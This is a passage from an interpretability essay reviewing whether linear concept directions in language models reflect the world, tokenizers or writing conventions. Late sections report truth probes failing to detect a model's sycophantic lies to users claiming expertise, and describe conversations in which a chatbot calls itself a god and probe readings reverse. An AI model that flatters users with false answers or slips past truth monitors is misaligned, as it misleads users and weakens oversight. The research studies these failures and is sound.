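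For places on a map, the waves vary in two dimensions. Some of the slow waves run mainly east to west and others north to south, so a linear probe can approximate longitude with one weighted sum of them and latitude with another. For evenly spaced points on scales that wrap around, Karkada and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error that gets smaller as the probe uses more waves. Halving the squared error takes about twice as many waves for a timeline and about four times as many for a map.

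They also tested a simple theory of the 48 contiguous US states, in which the co-occurrence of two states depends only on the distance between their centres. The theory predicted slow waves across the country, and similar waves appeared in word embeddings, a text-embedding model and Gemma-2-2B. The match is qualitative because they set the theory's two constants by eye.

So longitude can have a direction in a model even though the underlying map is a curved sheet. This also makes good linear decoding weaker evidence of a sophisticated internal map, because any method that compresses the word co-occurrence counts should allow it, provided that nearby places appear with similar words.

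### When the months never meet

Karkada and colleagues edited a table of how often words appear together, setting the value for each pair of months to what chance would predict. This corresponds to removing every sentence in which two months appear together. Eleven of the months still formed a circle in the right order in 1,000-dimensional embeddings built from a vocabulary of 25,000 words. (The researchers left out "May" because of its other meaning.) The dot products between months also came close to the original log-ratios, which the edit had erased.

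The information came from other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" appears more often near "August". When the researchers kept only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, with co-occurrences between months still removed, the circle reappeared. Using the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead did not restore it. However, the researchers picked the seasonal words by how closely their vectors matched those of the months. Randomly chosen words also helped, but less.

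Embeddings with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the whole table, including the erased entries, but these have only 1,000 dimensions, so they keep the patterns that many words share and lose most of the details. Only 144 of the table's 625 million entries are for pairs of months, but the time of year affects thousands of words. Karkada and colleagues prove that if enough words are seasonal, changing a fixed number of entries has a negligible effect on the main eigenvectors.

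This resembles the informal argument for natural abstractions, in which a system with limited capacity benefits from tracking information that many inputs share. But the time of year only partly resembles a natural latent. The mathematical model assumes mediation, meaning that seasonal words are independent once the time of year is known. In real text, "ski" and "slope" would tend to appear together in any season. Redundancy fails for single words, since "ski" narrows down the month but doesn't determine it, though a hundred seasonal words together may come close to determining it.

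The proofs also apply to word embeddings, whose only input is the counts, whereas a language model also processes each word in its context. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) measured how strongly a model's attention links each token to each other token on average, and used these averages to predict how the model's vectors change from layer to layer. In models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B, the averages predicted the changes better than co-occurrence statistics did, although the two are strongly correlated. Early in the training of three Pythia models, replacing attention with its average did not make the models' predictions worse. Later it did, because the models had begun to use the particular context. Counts therefore seem to explain a large part of the average geometry, but much less of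 what a trained model does with a given sentence.

### Counts as a route from the world

"Ski" appears near "December" because it snows in winter in the places that English Wikipedia's contributors mostly write about. The seasons affect what people do and so what they write, and the model learns the pattern from the word counts. The circle of months therefore comes from the seasons by way of text statistics. A rival explanation would have to explain why the counts would look the same in a world without seasons.

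The deletion experiment helps to rule out one such reason, that the circle reflects a list English speakers memorise. People recite the months in order, and calendars and date ranges put neighbouring months side by side. These habits could have produced the circle on their own, but they mainly affect how often two months appear together, and the circle remains when those pairs are deleted. Deleting the sentences themselves and training a language model on the remaining text would give more convincing evidence.

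A circular arrangement doesn't show that a concept is natural. Karkada and colleagues note that language models also arrange the days of the week in a circle, although the seven-day week doesn't match any astronomical cycle. People work on some days and rest on others, which presumably affects many words, so the same mathematics applies. Tracking the week would help any predictor of human behaviour, but it would be no use to an alien astronomer studying the Earth's climate. The counts show that one variable influences many words, but we have to look outside the text to find out what kind of variable it is.

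Text can also distort the information about the world that models learn from it. Places and dates are useful for checking this because we know the true distances between them. Where the way people write doesn't reflect those distances, the distances in the model should match the map or the calendar if a direction tracks a variable in the world, and writers' habits if it tracks how people write.

### Decoded maps and real ones

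*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) compared the geometry of language models' representations of city and country names with real geography and found only a limited match, which was closest in the larger models. The paper suggested that models learn geography from higher-order co-occurrence, in which two place names are similar because they appear with similar words, even if they rarely appear together.

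The best-known maps of places recovered from language models come from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the Llama-2 models and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. On places not used to fit the probes, the probe for the largest model explained 91% of the variance. The corresponding values were 84% for the year in which historical figures died and only 36% for the locations of places within New York City.

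Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out a weakness in their own evidence. A model might represent only which country a place is in. The probe could then assign each country its coordinates, and all the geometry would come from the probe. To check this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data and tested the probe on places in that country. They measured error as the share of other places that were closer to the true location than the prediction was, which is 50% for a random guess. For the largest model, this error rose from 7% to 16% when they left the country out. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not at the right location, which Gurnee and Tegmark considered weak evidence for a learned map.

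In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) ran the same test on vectors that involve no language model. With GloVe, a place's vector is the average of the vectors for the words in its name. Wikipedia2Vec gives each Wikipedia article its own vector, so places that share a name have different vectors. Each vector is based on the words around links to the article and on the articles it is linked with. The table covers the places and people that have all the vectors.

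| Vectors | Variance explained, latitude / longitude | Median error, places | Variance explained, year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 48% / 55% | 3,480 km | 54% | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 79% / 79% | 2,448 km | 80% | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 77% / 81% | 1,192 km | 74% | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 89% / 90% | 758 km | 82% | 84 |

The fixed vectors do well, which supports the account that Karkada and colleagues give. The language models locate places much more precisely, but Barenholtz shows that a high score requires little precision. Someone who knew only each place's country, and guessed the average location of that country's places, would explain 96 to 97% of the variance, more than any model in the table. For year of death, knowing the century is enough to explain nearly all of the variance.

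He also looked for words whose vectors were closer to those of places further east or west. Eastern places were closer to "learnt", "organising" and "centred", and western ones to "ucla" and "purdue". The eastern words have British spellings, so a probe could read longitude partly from the habits of editors. Spelling carries information about location, and a model that used it would predict text better. But it is a convention, and it would mislead the probe in a collection of text where everyone used American spelling.

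In Llama-2-7B, the ordinary probe ordered places within a country only weakly, with correlations of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz removed everything in the model's vectors that indicated the country and fitted a new probe, the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. They fell only to 0.46 and 0.39 when he also removed what the GloVe vectors could predict. So the model has some local geography that country labels and simple word averages don't explain, though better word statistics might.

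Barenholtz also ran a harder test, leaving out one continent at a time. For all the vectors, predictions for the missing continents were worse than guessing the average location. This counts against a single longitude direction that works everywhere. It is weaker evidence against a map, because a linear probe fitted to one part of a curved surface can predict badly on another.

Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding can't distinguish a representation of the world from fixed associations between words. That seems right, but the natural abstraction hypothesis requires only that the summary track something other learners would also find, not that the mechanism be sophisticated. A set of country labels would be weak evidence of this because people drew the borders. The local geography within countries is better evidence.

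Other experiments train models on data that contains no ordinary writing. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) studies small models trained from scratch on data from geometry problems about 5,075 real cities and 100 invented ones. A follow-up, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), uses statements such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which give the distance between two numbered cities but never their coordinates. The statements mix cities freely, so a model probably has to infer the map from the distances rather than from how often cities appear together. The follow-up trained the same network with 278 random seeds, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data, and it links later generalisation to the representation that each run formed. If so, models trained on identical data about one world can still form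 different representations.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) trained a model on random walks through Manhattan and recovered a highly accurate street map from its internal vectors. But intersections clustered mainly by which moves were legal from them, and more weakly by how close they were to each other. This makes sense because the model's task was to predict the next move. Faithful training data therefore doesn't guarantee that distances between a model's vectors will match distances on the ground.

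### Where the geometry follows what people mention

Writers mention some places far more often than others, and this affects the models trained on their text. *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (2023) found that the probabilities ten models gave to countries closely followed how often training text mentions them. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021) found that in BERT, an older model, some countries' names spread over a larger region of the embedding space than others, even in identical sentences. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024) found that larger models were more geographically biased than smaller ones.

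A timeline shows the difference most clearly, because calendar years are all about the same length. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. The larger models separated years near the present most sharply and compressed more distant years roughly logarithmically. They rated future years as especially similar to one another. Text-embedding models also bunched future years together, which Li and colleagues attribute to the lack of distinct, documented events for those years.

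Placing far-future years close together distorts the calendar, but it is more reasonable if the model is supposed to represent what anyone can know about each year, since a forecaster in 2025 has little to distinguish 2412 from 2413. The logarithmic compression of the past is more likely to reflect what writers care about. Karkada and colleagues found a smaller example of this in the kinks at both world wars in the otherwise smooth curve of years, which they attribute to the large number of Wikipedia articles about the wars.

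Tense, one of the standard examples of a concept direction, also depends on when people wrote the text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimated the "current year" of 13 models from the verb tenses they predicted after phrases such as "In 1999 there". On average, the estimate was within 0.85 years of the model's training cutoff, and in OLMo 2 it shifted when the developers changed the data between training stages. The year at which a model switches from "was" to "will be" therefore depends on its training data, even though the order of the years is a fact about the world.

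## Comparisons across tokenizers and human languages

The statistics of a text depend on the language it is written in and on how a model's tokenizer splits it into units. If concept directions reflect the world rather than the way text encodes it, they should persist when either the language or the tokenizer changes.

### A word with no vector

The theorems about identical predictions don't cover comparisons across tokenizers, because they assume the models share a token vocabulary. Marconato and colleagues hypothesise that, under suitable conditions on the probabilities, their result extends to the tokens two vocabularies have in common, but they haven't proved it.

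The obstacle is that a model stores unembeddings only for tokens. Suppose one model has single tokens for "easy", "easiest", "lucky" and "luckiest", while another builds these words from "eas", "luck", "y" and "iest". The second model has no vector for "luckiest", so there is nothing to compare with the first model's. It still gives the word a probability, which is the probability of "luck" multiplied by the probability of "iest" after "luck". When we compare "luckiest" with "lucky", the probability of "luck" cancels, leaving

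log [ p(luckiest | x) / p(lucky | x) ] = f(x, luck)·(g(iest) − g(y)),

where f(x, luck) is the embedding of the context with "luck" added to the end.

The step from "easy" to "easiest" is now the same vector, g(iest) − g(y). The parallel that looked like a discovery in the first model follows automatically in the second from where the tokenizer splits the words. The log-ratio is also now a linear function of a later embedding. It would be a linear function of f(x) as well only if the model had relational linearity in that direction, with "luck" as the query, which is not guaranteed.

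Tokens that appear in both vocabularies are hard to compare too. If both models have the token "luck", the second gives it the combined probability of every word that starts with those letters, but the first gives it little more than the probability of the word "luck" itself. The models could assign the same probability to every string of letters and still assign different probabilities to that token. In practice, models with different vocabularies also assign markedly different probabilities to the same characters, according to a study by Lesci and others cited in *TREX* (2026).

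*Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) describes a method that relies on something close to the conjecture to give one model (the recipient) the vocabulary of another (the donor). If the recipient lacks a token, the method writes the donor's vector for it as a weighted sum of the donor's vectors for a few shared tokens, then applies the same weights to the recipient's vectors for those tokens. If a linear map connected the two sets of vectors, the weights would carry over exactly, so the success of such transplants is a rough test of whether such a map exists.

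The objections about tokenization and text statistics overlap. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) points out that developers learn a tokenizer's vocabulary from a corpus, so the tokenizer carries information about text before anyone trains a model. For example, "iest" might become a token just because it is common. In an extreme case the paper cites, transformers trained on characters from some artificial sources of text learn only how common each character is, but with a suitable tokenizer, even a model that uses only token frequencies predicts almost as well as possible. Two models with the same tokenizer may therefore share some structure that comes from the tokenizer rather than from their training.

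### Changing the tokenizer, or removing it

To isolate the effect of the tokenizer, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, trained 14 models of about a billion parameters on the same mixture of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi, each with a different existing tokenizer. The vocabularies ranged from 259 entries, for a byte-level tokenizer, to over 256,000. Tokens that appeared in several vocabularies started with the same random vector in each model. The amount of training text still differed, because every model trained on 100 billion tokens and some tokenizers fit more text into a token. The byte-level model trained on about 100 gigabytes of text, and the model with Gemma-2's tokenizer on 471.

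The benchmark measures how well a model answers questions that contain typos, missing accents or unusual formatting. The tokenizer affected the results a good deal, but the benchmark doesn't measure concept directions. The models are public, though, so researchers could test whether they share these directions by finding a direction for tense in one model and transferring it to the other 13.

Byte-level models offer a different kind of evidence because they read English text one letter at a time and have to find the words themselves. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, had such a model copy strings of English words with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, its attention repeatedly went to a few positions near the ends of words, as if the model had gathered each word's information there. The researchers then averaged the vectors within each short stretch of text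 and ran 7 of the model's 28 layers on only the averages. The model performed almost as well as before, but the same change badly hurt the performance of a model with an ordinary tokenizer.

Word-like units therefore don't require a tokenizer. The model had some help, though, because its inputs included vectors for short sequences of bytes as well as single bytes, and a second byte-level model selected the stretches of bytes. The finding also concerns words rather than concepts such as tense.

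*Bolmo* (2025) bears more directly on concepts. It converts existing models with ordinary tokenizers into byte-level models that perform as well or better. Once a base model has been converted, versions of it that were trained further can be converted too, without retraining. Much of what a model has learned is apparently usable with either tokens or bytes. But the original models learned it with a tokenizer, so we can't infer that a byte-level model trained from scratch would develop the same directions.

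### Digits and remainders

Numbers are a good test case because tokenizers split them differently and we know exactly what a number is. Llama 3 has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, while Mistral 7B splits numbers into single digits. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave both models the numbers up to 2,000 and fitted probes that place each digit on a circle, with the digit t at (cos 36t°, sin 36t°). On numbers not used to fit them, the probes recovered every digit 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% of the time in Mistral, averaged over all but the earliest layers. In most other bases, the probes succeeded less than 20% of the time. A probe that placed the whole number on one circle found the exact value less than 1% of the time.

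They also edited Llama's internal code for individual digits. For example, turning the tens digit half a circle should change 375 into 325. Llama gave exactly the intended number 10% of the time when they edited the tens digit and 15% of the time for the other two digits, compared with 0.1% for a random replacement. It came close about half the time. So Llama uses this code, though it may also use others.

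The Llama result is the more informative of the two. Llama's tokenizer encodes "375" as a single token, with nothing to indicate that it contains a 7, so the model must have learned the digits from how people use numbers in text. This weakens the tokenization objection but supports the objection from convention, since base ten is a human choice and not a property of quantity.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a related encoding of numbers, in which the vectors for successive numbers repeat a pattern every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. They found these cycles in every system they examined that was trained on ordinary text, including transformers, recurrent networks and GloVe. The cycles even appear in how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people favour round numbers.

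A cycle doesn't guarantee a usable concept, however. Fu and colleagues also checked whether a linear probe could read a number's last digit, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A transformer scored 85 and a modern recurrent design 78, but an LSTM (an older recurrent design) stayed at chance, although all three had the same training text and tokenizer. Their proof uses a simple construction to show how this can happen. Place each number on a line at

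5 × (last digit) + B × (number of whole tens).

If B is 0.03, the numbers under 1,000 ending in 7 have values between 35 and 38, and the values for those ending in 8 start at 40, so the endings are easy to separate. If B is 31, the values for numbers ending in 7 range from 35 to 3,104 and overlap those for every other ending, and no linear classifier can get more than 11% right. The ten-number cycle is equally strong in both cases, so a researcher who looked only for cycles would conclude that all these models had converged.

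The LSTM's failure looks like evidence that convergence depends on architecture, since its score rose from chance to 39 when the researchers added connections that let information skip layers. The theorems allow such a dependence because the two models may make different predictions.

Fu and colleagues trained models only on addition and found that what the models learned depended on the tokenizer. When the numbers had up to nine digits and each token held three, probes could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When every number and sum was a single token, the probes stayed near chance, and the cycles varied with the random seed and the training algorithm. In a further test on six-digit addition, where only the tokenizer differed, the model learned the code with three-digit tokens but not with six-digit tokens.

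This happens because splitting the answer into several tokens makes the model compute a remainder. In 617,845 + 200,300 = 818,145, the last token of the answer comes from 845 + 300 = 1,145, of which the model writes 145 and carries the thousand. It therefore has to find the remainder after division by 1,000, which involves finding the last digit and whether the number is odd. The task alone does not make these concepts useful, because a model that writes the whole answer as one token never needs a remainder.

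The numeral system also affects which remainders probes can recover. When Fu and colleagues wrote the numbers in base 15, the probes could recover remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, but in base 16 they could recover none. The familiar cycles of 2, 5 and 10 therefore come from writing numbers in base 10.

One result hints at a representation less tied to notation. A number's remainder after division by 7 is the same in any notation, and its decimal digits give no easy clue to it. Fu and colleagues probed eight published models for this remainder. Seven scored close to chance, but DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest, scored 84. This is only one model, and it differs from the others in more than size, but it is the kind of result we would expect if better predictors come to represent numbers as well as numerals.

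The tokenizer also affects when a model represents something. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small transformers on three-digit addition and varied the tokenization of the question and the answer separately. They wrote numbers backwards, so that the units came first, and probed each model at the equals sign, just before it began to answer. In models that answered one digit at a time, only the units digit was readable, and probe accuracy on the tens and hundreds stayed near chance. In models that answered with a single token, all three digits were readable by the last layer. The tokenization of the question made almost no difference.

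This is compatible with Levy and Geva's result, because they probed numbers already in the model's input, not an answer it was about to generate. It also fits the earlier observation that the last-layer embedding encodes whatever is relevant to the next token. But it can mislead anyone who compares models with different tokenizers at a fixed position, because one model may appear to lack a concept that it computes two tokens later.

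### Grammar in 23 languages

Comparing human languages tests the objection from convention. Different languages can express that something happened in the past or that there is more than one of something. If models have a direction for the past itself, the same direction should work across languages.

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, tested this in Llama-3-8B, whose training text is more than 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages. For each of those languages, they fitted linear probes for grammatical concepts such as number, tense and gender. They then split the models' middle-layer vectors into features with a sparse autoencoder and picked the 32 features with the most influence on each probe. Different languages shared up to half of these features for the same concept. Feature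 sets for different concepts overlapped by only 13.9% on average, though this is a rough baseline because the overlap was calculated slightly differently.

The probes relied on features shared between languages. When the researchers removed every feature that served at least two languages, the average accuracy of Llama's probes fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%.

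These figures concern the probes, so Brinkmann and colleagues also changed single features while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. The same feature could, for instance, turn the present tense into the past in more than one language. Changing one feature was often enough to change the intended concept, though not for every concept, and other concepts rarely changed. However, the researchers usually had to push a feature far beyond its natural range, and the model sometimes produced nonsense.

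Other work transfers directions between languages more directly. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) took directions for types of figurative language from one language and applied them while the model wrote in another. On average, the rate of the intended type rose from 12.1% to 20.4%. The average rose in 23 of 24 model-language pairs, and in one model, directions from other languages improved results in Bengali by 4.4 to 8.7 percentage points. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) steered three models towards positive or negative sentiment in 11 languages, with effects that varied by model and language. Because the main direction came from word lists in several languages, this shows that one direction can work in many languages, but not that each language would yield that direction on its own.

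### Mixed text and the weight of English

A single multilingual model is a poor test of convergence. It processes all its languages through the same layers, which have limited capacity, so sharing features saves space. Web pages also mix languages and include translations, from which a model could learn directly that "house" and "casa" mean the same thing.

Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained models with different proportions of translated sentences. The languages reached a similar level of alignment without translations, though translations may have brought them together sooner. The remaining possible explanations for the alignment are the model's shared layers and the names, numerals and borrowed words that the languages have in common.

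Training a separate model for each language removes these. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models that had each learned a single language from its own corpus. An English and a German model given translations of the same sentences produced internal vectors with similar geometry. A rotation from one model's vectors to the other's could also transfer factual content. The main findings held for five models of about a billion parameters from different research groups.

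This result is the best evidence in this area for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The models shared no parameters or training documents, yet a rotation was enough to align their representations. This rules out the explanation that one model was merely saving space.

But the alignment was stronger for more closely related languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found a similar pattern in Llama 3.2 1B, where related languages shared more features and the Romance languages had especially high overlap. If alignment depended only on the world the languages describe, how closely they are related shouldn't matter. Related languages have similar grammar and vocabulary, and their speakers may also write about more similar things. Either would make models agree for reasons that have little to do with the structure of the world. However,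 alignment also increased with model size and the amount of data, as the hypothesis predicts.

English could also explain some of the sharing. Brinkmann and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that models trained mostly on English have concepts biased towards English. Since Aya's features overlapped about as much as Llama's, English-heavy training can't be the whole explanation. But the researchers trained both models' autoencoders on mostly English text, so the autoencoders may have been better at finding distinctions that English makes.

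### Conventions have directions too

Tense and number are favourable cases, because events happen at different times and two parents are two people in any language. Grammatical gender is less favourable. In Spanish, *casa* (house) is feminine and *papel* (paper) is masculine, but nobody could learn this by examining houses or paper. The word for "bridge" is feminine in German and masculine in Spanish.

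Yet models represent gender in much the same way as number. In Brinkmann and colleagues' study, one feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) found linear gender directions in Spanish and French, but cautions that they may partly reflect the masculine–feminine system the two languages share.

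Grammatical gender is only partly a convention. For people and some animals it often matches sex, which may explain part of the sharing. *Quantifying the Semantic Core of Gender Systems* (2019) found a significant correlation between gender and meaning in 18 languages even for inanimate nouns, whose gender some linguists regard as effectively arbitrary. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) found that in Wikipedia text in five languages, a noun's gender also correlates with the words writers use to describe it. But these correlations don't determine each noun's gender, and a model needs the correct gender for nearly every noun to write correct Spanish.

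Categories allow a more direct comparison between convention and nature. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied hierarchies such as Japan within Eastern Asia within Asia. They fitted linear maps on one part of each hierarchy and tested them on another. For locations, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. They measured how often the resulting directions picked the right group, and how often an edit made the model prefer a different group. They tested each model only on items it could classify correctly when asked. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the levels of each hierarchy.

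| Domain | Example | Groups at the example's level | Right group | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Japan, in Eastern Asia | 22 | 68% | 67% |
| Organisations | The New York Times Company, a media company | 21 | 93% | 57% |
| People | Lionel Messi, a soccer player | 35 | 89% | 65% |
| Organisms | Dolphin, a cetacean | 87 | 72% | 57% |

Biologists group dolphins with whales because they share ancestors, which makes the group a natural category. The border between Eastern Asia and its neighbours depends partly on geography, but a statistician could have drawn it elsewhere, and people invented types of company for their own purposes. The directions for company types were nonetheless more accurate than those for organisms, and the edits worked equally often. This doesn't mean that models represent conventions better, because there were four times as many groups of organisms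 to choose from. Research topics, another human scheme, did worst, with 52% accuracy and 35% of edits working. These scores show no sign of a gap between natural and conventional categories.

Colour is an intermediate case. Sakata and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abdou and others, which found that language models encode the structure of human colour perception well. That structure depends on human eyes as well as on light, and languages divide colours differently. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for light and dark blue.

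So linearity alone can't identify natural concepts. We find linear directions for the past tense, the grammatical gender of the word for "house" and the boundary of Eastern Asia. The decimal digits of a number are also easier to recover exactly than its value.

One can reply that conventions are part of the world. Spanish speakers say "la casa blanca" (the white house), and anything that had to predict them, human or alien, would need the concept of grammatical gender. The theory of natural latents supports this reply. "La" and "blanca" each reveal that the noun is feminine, so gender is redundant over the article and the adjective. Given that the noun is feminine and singular, the choice between "la" and "una" presumably tells us little about the adjective's ending, so gender also comes close to mediating between the article and the ending. By the formal definition, then, a convention can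 be a good approximate natural latent of a text.

I think this reply is correct, but it narrows the hypothesis. As with the seven-day week, what learners converge on then depends on what they are trying to predict, and only learners that predict Spanish will converge on the gender of *casa*. Support for the broader claim that many kinds of learner will share a concept has to come from concepts that remain when the convention changes. The addition experiments failed to show this, because the model encoded the same sums differently when the researchers changed the base.

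## Whether a direction survives a change of data

Writing numbers in base 15 changes a model's training data without changing arithmetic. Switching to a different collection of text usually changes much more, because the new text describes other events and comes from writers with other habits. Suppose one model fits a data distribution P perfectly and another fits a distribution Q perfectly. If even one continuation of a shared context has different probabilities in P and Q, the models' predictions differ, so the theorems about identical predictions don't apply. The models may still share directions, but those theorems can't explain why.

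### One word in a lottery advertisement

Let P be the distribution that the upright four-token model fits, in which the step from "easy" to "easiest" equals the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Adding many lottery advertisements to the data gives a second distribution, Q. The advertisements don't change the next-word probabilities for the sentence about exams, but after "Of all our players, she was the" they multiply the probability of "luckiest" relative to each of the other three words by 7.4.

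| Context | log [p(easiest) / p(easy)], P and Q | log [p(luckiest) / p(lucky)], P | log [p(luckiest) / p(lucky)], Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of all the exams, this was the | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Of all our players, she was the | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If the steps were parallel, one log-ratio would be the same multiple, β, of the other in every context. But β would have to be 1 in the exam sentence and 3 in the lottery sentence, so no model that fits Q can have parallel steps, whatever its architecture or width. The upright model can fit both sentences if "luckiest" moves from (1, 1) to about (1.86, 1.57), but then the step from "lucky" is (1.86, 0.57), which is not parallel to the step from "easy", which is still (1, 0).

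Changing the data does no harm if P and Q differ only in how often each context occurs. The next-token probabilities then stay the same, so two perfect models still agree on every context that both collections contain. Real text may often be close to this case, since one can usually tell from a long context whether it comes from an advertisement. But the parallel has to hold in every context, so advertisements can break it even if they never share a context with anything else.

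For the same reason, some parallels are more informative than others. Log-ratios that are proportional over a large set of contexts are also proportional over any part of it. So a direction in a model of very varied text should carry over to a model of part of that text, as long as the next-token probabilities in those contexts don't change. But a direction in a model of exam papers may not carry over to a model of web text.

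### Truth probes on new questions

Researchers can test a smaller change by fitting a probe on one set of examples and trying it on another. Both sets are run through the same trained model, so success doesn't show that a model trained on different data would have the direction. Failure is more informative, because a direction that separates true from false only in sentences about cities does not represent a general concept of truth.

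Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes on true and false statements at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one (0.5 is guessing). In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe fitted on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probe scored close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, getting almost every comparison backwards. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. A "truth direction" from the early layers therefore mixes truth with whether the sentence contains "not", which testing only affirmative sentences would not reveal.

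Some probes transferred well in later layers. One fitted on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" scored an average of 0.96 on three kinds of statement about cities, which is hard to explain by shared vocabulary. But a probe fitted on "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", with two cities listed, scored only 0.57 when the list had five cities, although a probe fitted on the longer lists reached 0.82. Transfer from two-step to three-step sums also failed. Those failures are harder to interpret, because a model that can't do the sum has no truth value to represent, and Poulis and colleagues didn't analyse the models' own answers. Longer problems also make longer sentences, which may itself have affected transfer.

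The direction can also change with the wording of the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" in front of the simple facts about cities, they found a direction almost at right angles to the one found without the question.

Other researchers have reached opposite conclusions about how well truth directions generalize. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted probes on medical indications and tested them on the locations of cities, and found an average correlation of 0.818 between the probes' predictions and the truth (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes generally failed to carry over between tasks. These results can both be true, because the second paper probed whether the model's own answer was correct, which is a different property from the truth of a sentence someone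 else wrote.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile such findings in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They built five sets of statements, which were true or false by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or ethically. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe fitted on any one set worked well on the others. But all five probes did little better than chance on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one kind, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instructions. A probe fitted on this second kind had an AUROC of 0.28 on the five ordinary sets, well below chance.

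A probe fitted on all the datasets at once did well on each of them, and Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside narrower ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because such a probe can combine separate directions. Suppose truth about cities moves the vectors along one axis and truth about sums moves them along another, at right angles to the first. A probe along either axis is useless for the other topic, but a probe pointing halfway between them separates true from false statements on both. A space of 8,192 dimensions allows many such combinations. The transfers between the five ordinary sets are better evidence of something shared, since a probe fitted on fiction could not have combined directions for fiction and logic. The steering results are also evidence against the model using the general direction as its concept of truth, because steering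 along that direction slightly lowered performance, while steering along the narrower ones raised the model's confidence in correct answers.

One comparison does change the training data, because it sets the original Llama-70B, a text predictor, against the chat version that developers made by training it further on different material. Probes fitted on ordinary truth detected lies that flatter users with an AUROC of 0.74 in the original and only 0.62 in the chat version. The two models share an architecture and most of their training, but the extra training made the directions for ordinary truth and for flattering lies less similar.

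### A direction that flips during a conversation

True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a language model can predict text better by tracking which kind it is reading. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers this as one plausible origin for truth directions. In Pythia-6.9B, it found a signal that grew gradually across the layers when four factual statements followed a context that was entirely true or entirely false. If this account is right, the direction depends on writers grouping true statements together and false ones together, and learning it would help a model much less if the training data mixed the two at random.

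It would also make the direction sensitive to the kind of text in progress. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found examples of this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, supplied both possible answers, and fitted a probe to separate the factual answers from the false ones. Then they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. On new questions, the probe rated the false answers as more factual. A direction for ethics flipped in the same way.

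The probe might have found only which answer was expected in context. To rule that out, the researchers refitted it on ordinary and opposite-day questions together, so that it had to mark facts correctly in both. They then replayed two conversations, one in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness and one in which a chatbot comes to describe itself as a god. The probe's ratings stayed roughly the same for basic science questions but reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation. In a staged argument between two copies of a model, the ratings swung back and forth as each side spoke. Science fiction on similar themes had much less effect when the prompt presented it as a story.

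The network's weights don't change during a conversation, so the differences between unembedding vectors don't change either. But the conversation can change which statements fall on each side of the probe. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model represents what fits the role it is playing. This would be useful for predicting text, since the next words depend on what the speaker would say and only indirectly on what is true. However, their evidence is narrow. They used few conversations, the effect was weak or absent in the smallest Gemma model, and they could repeat only the opposite-day test on Qwen3 14B because it answered the harder questions too unreliably.

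### How the data sets the angle

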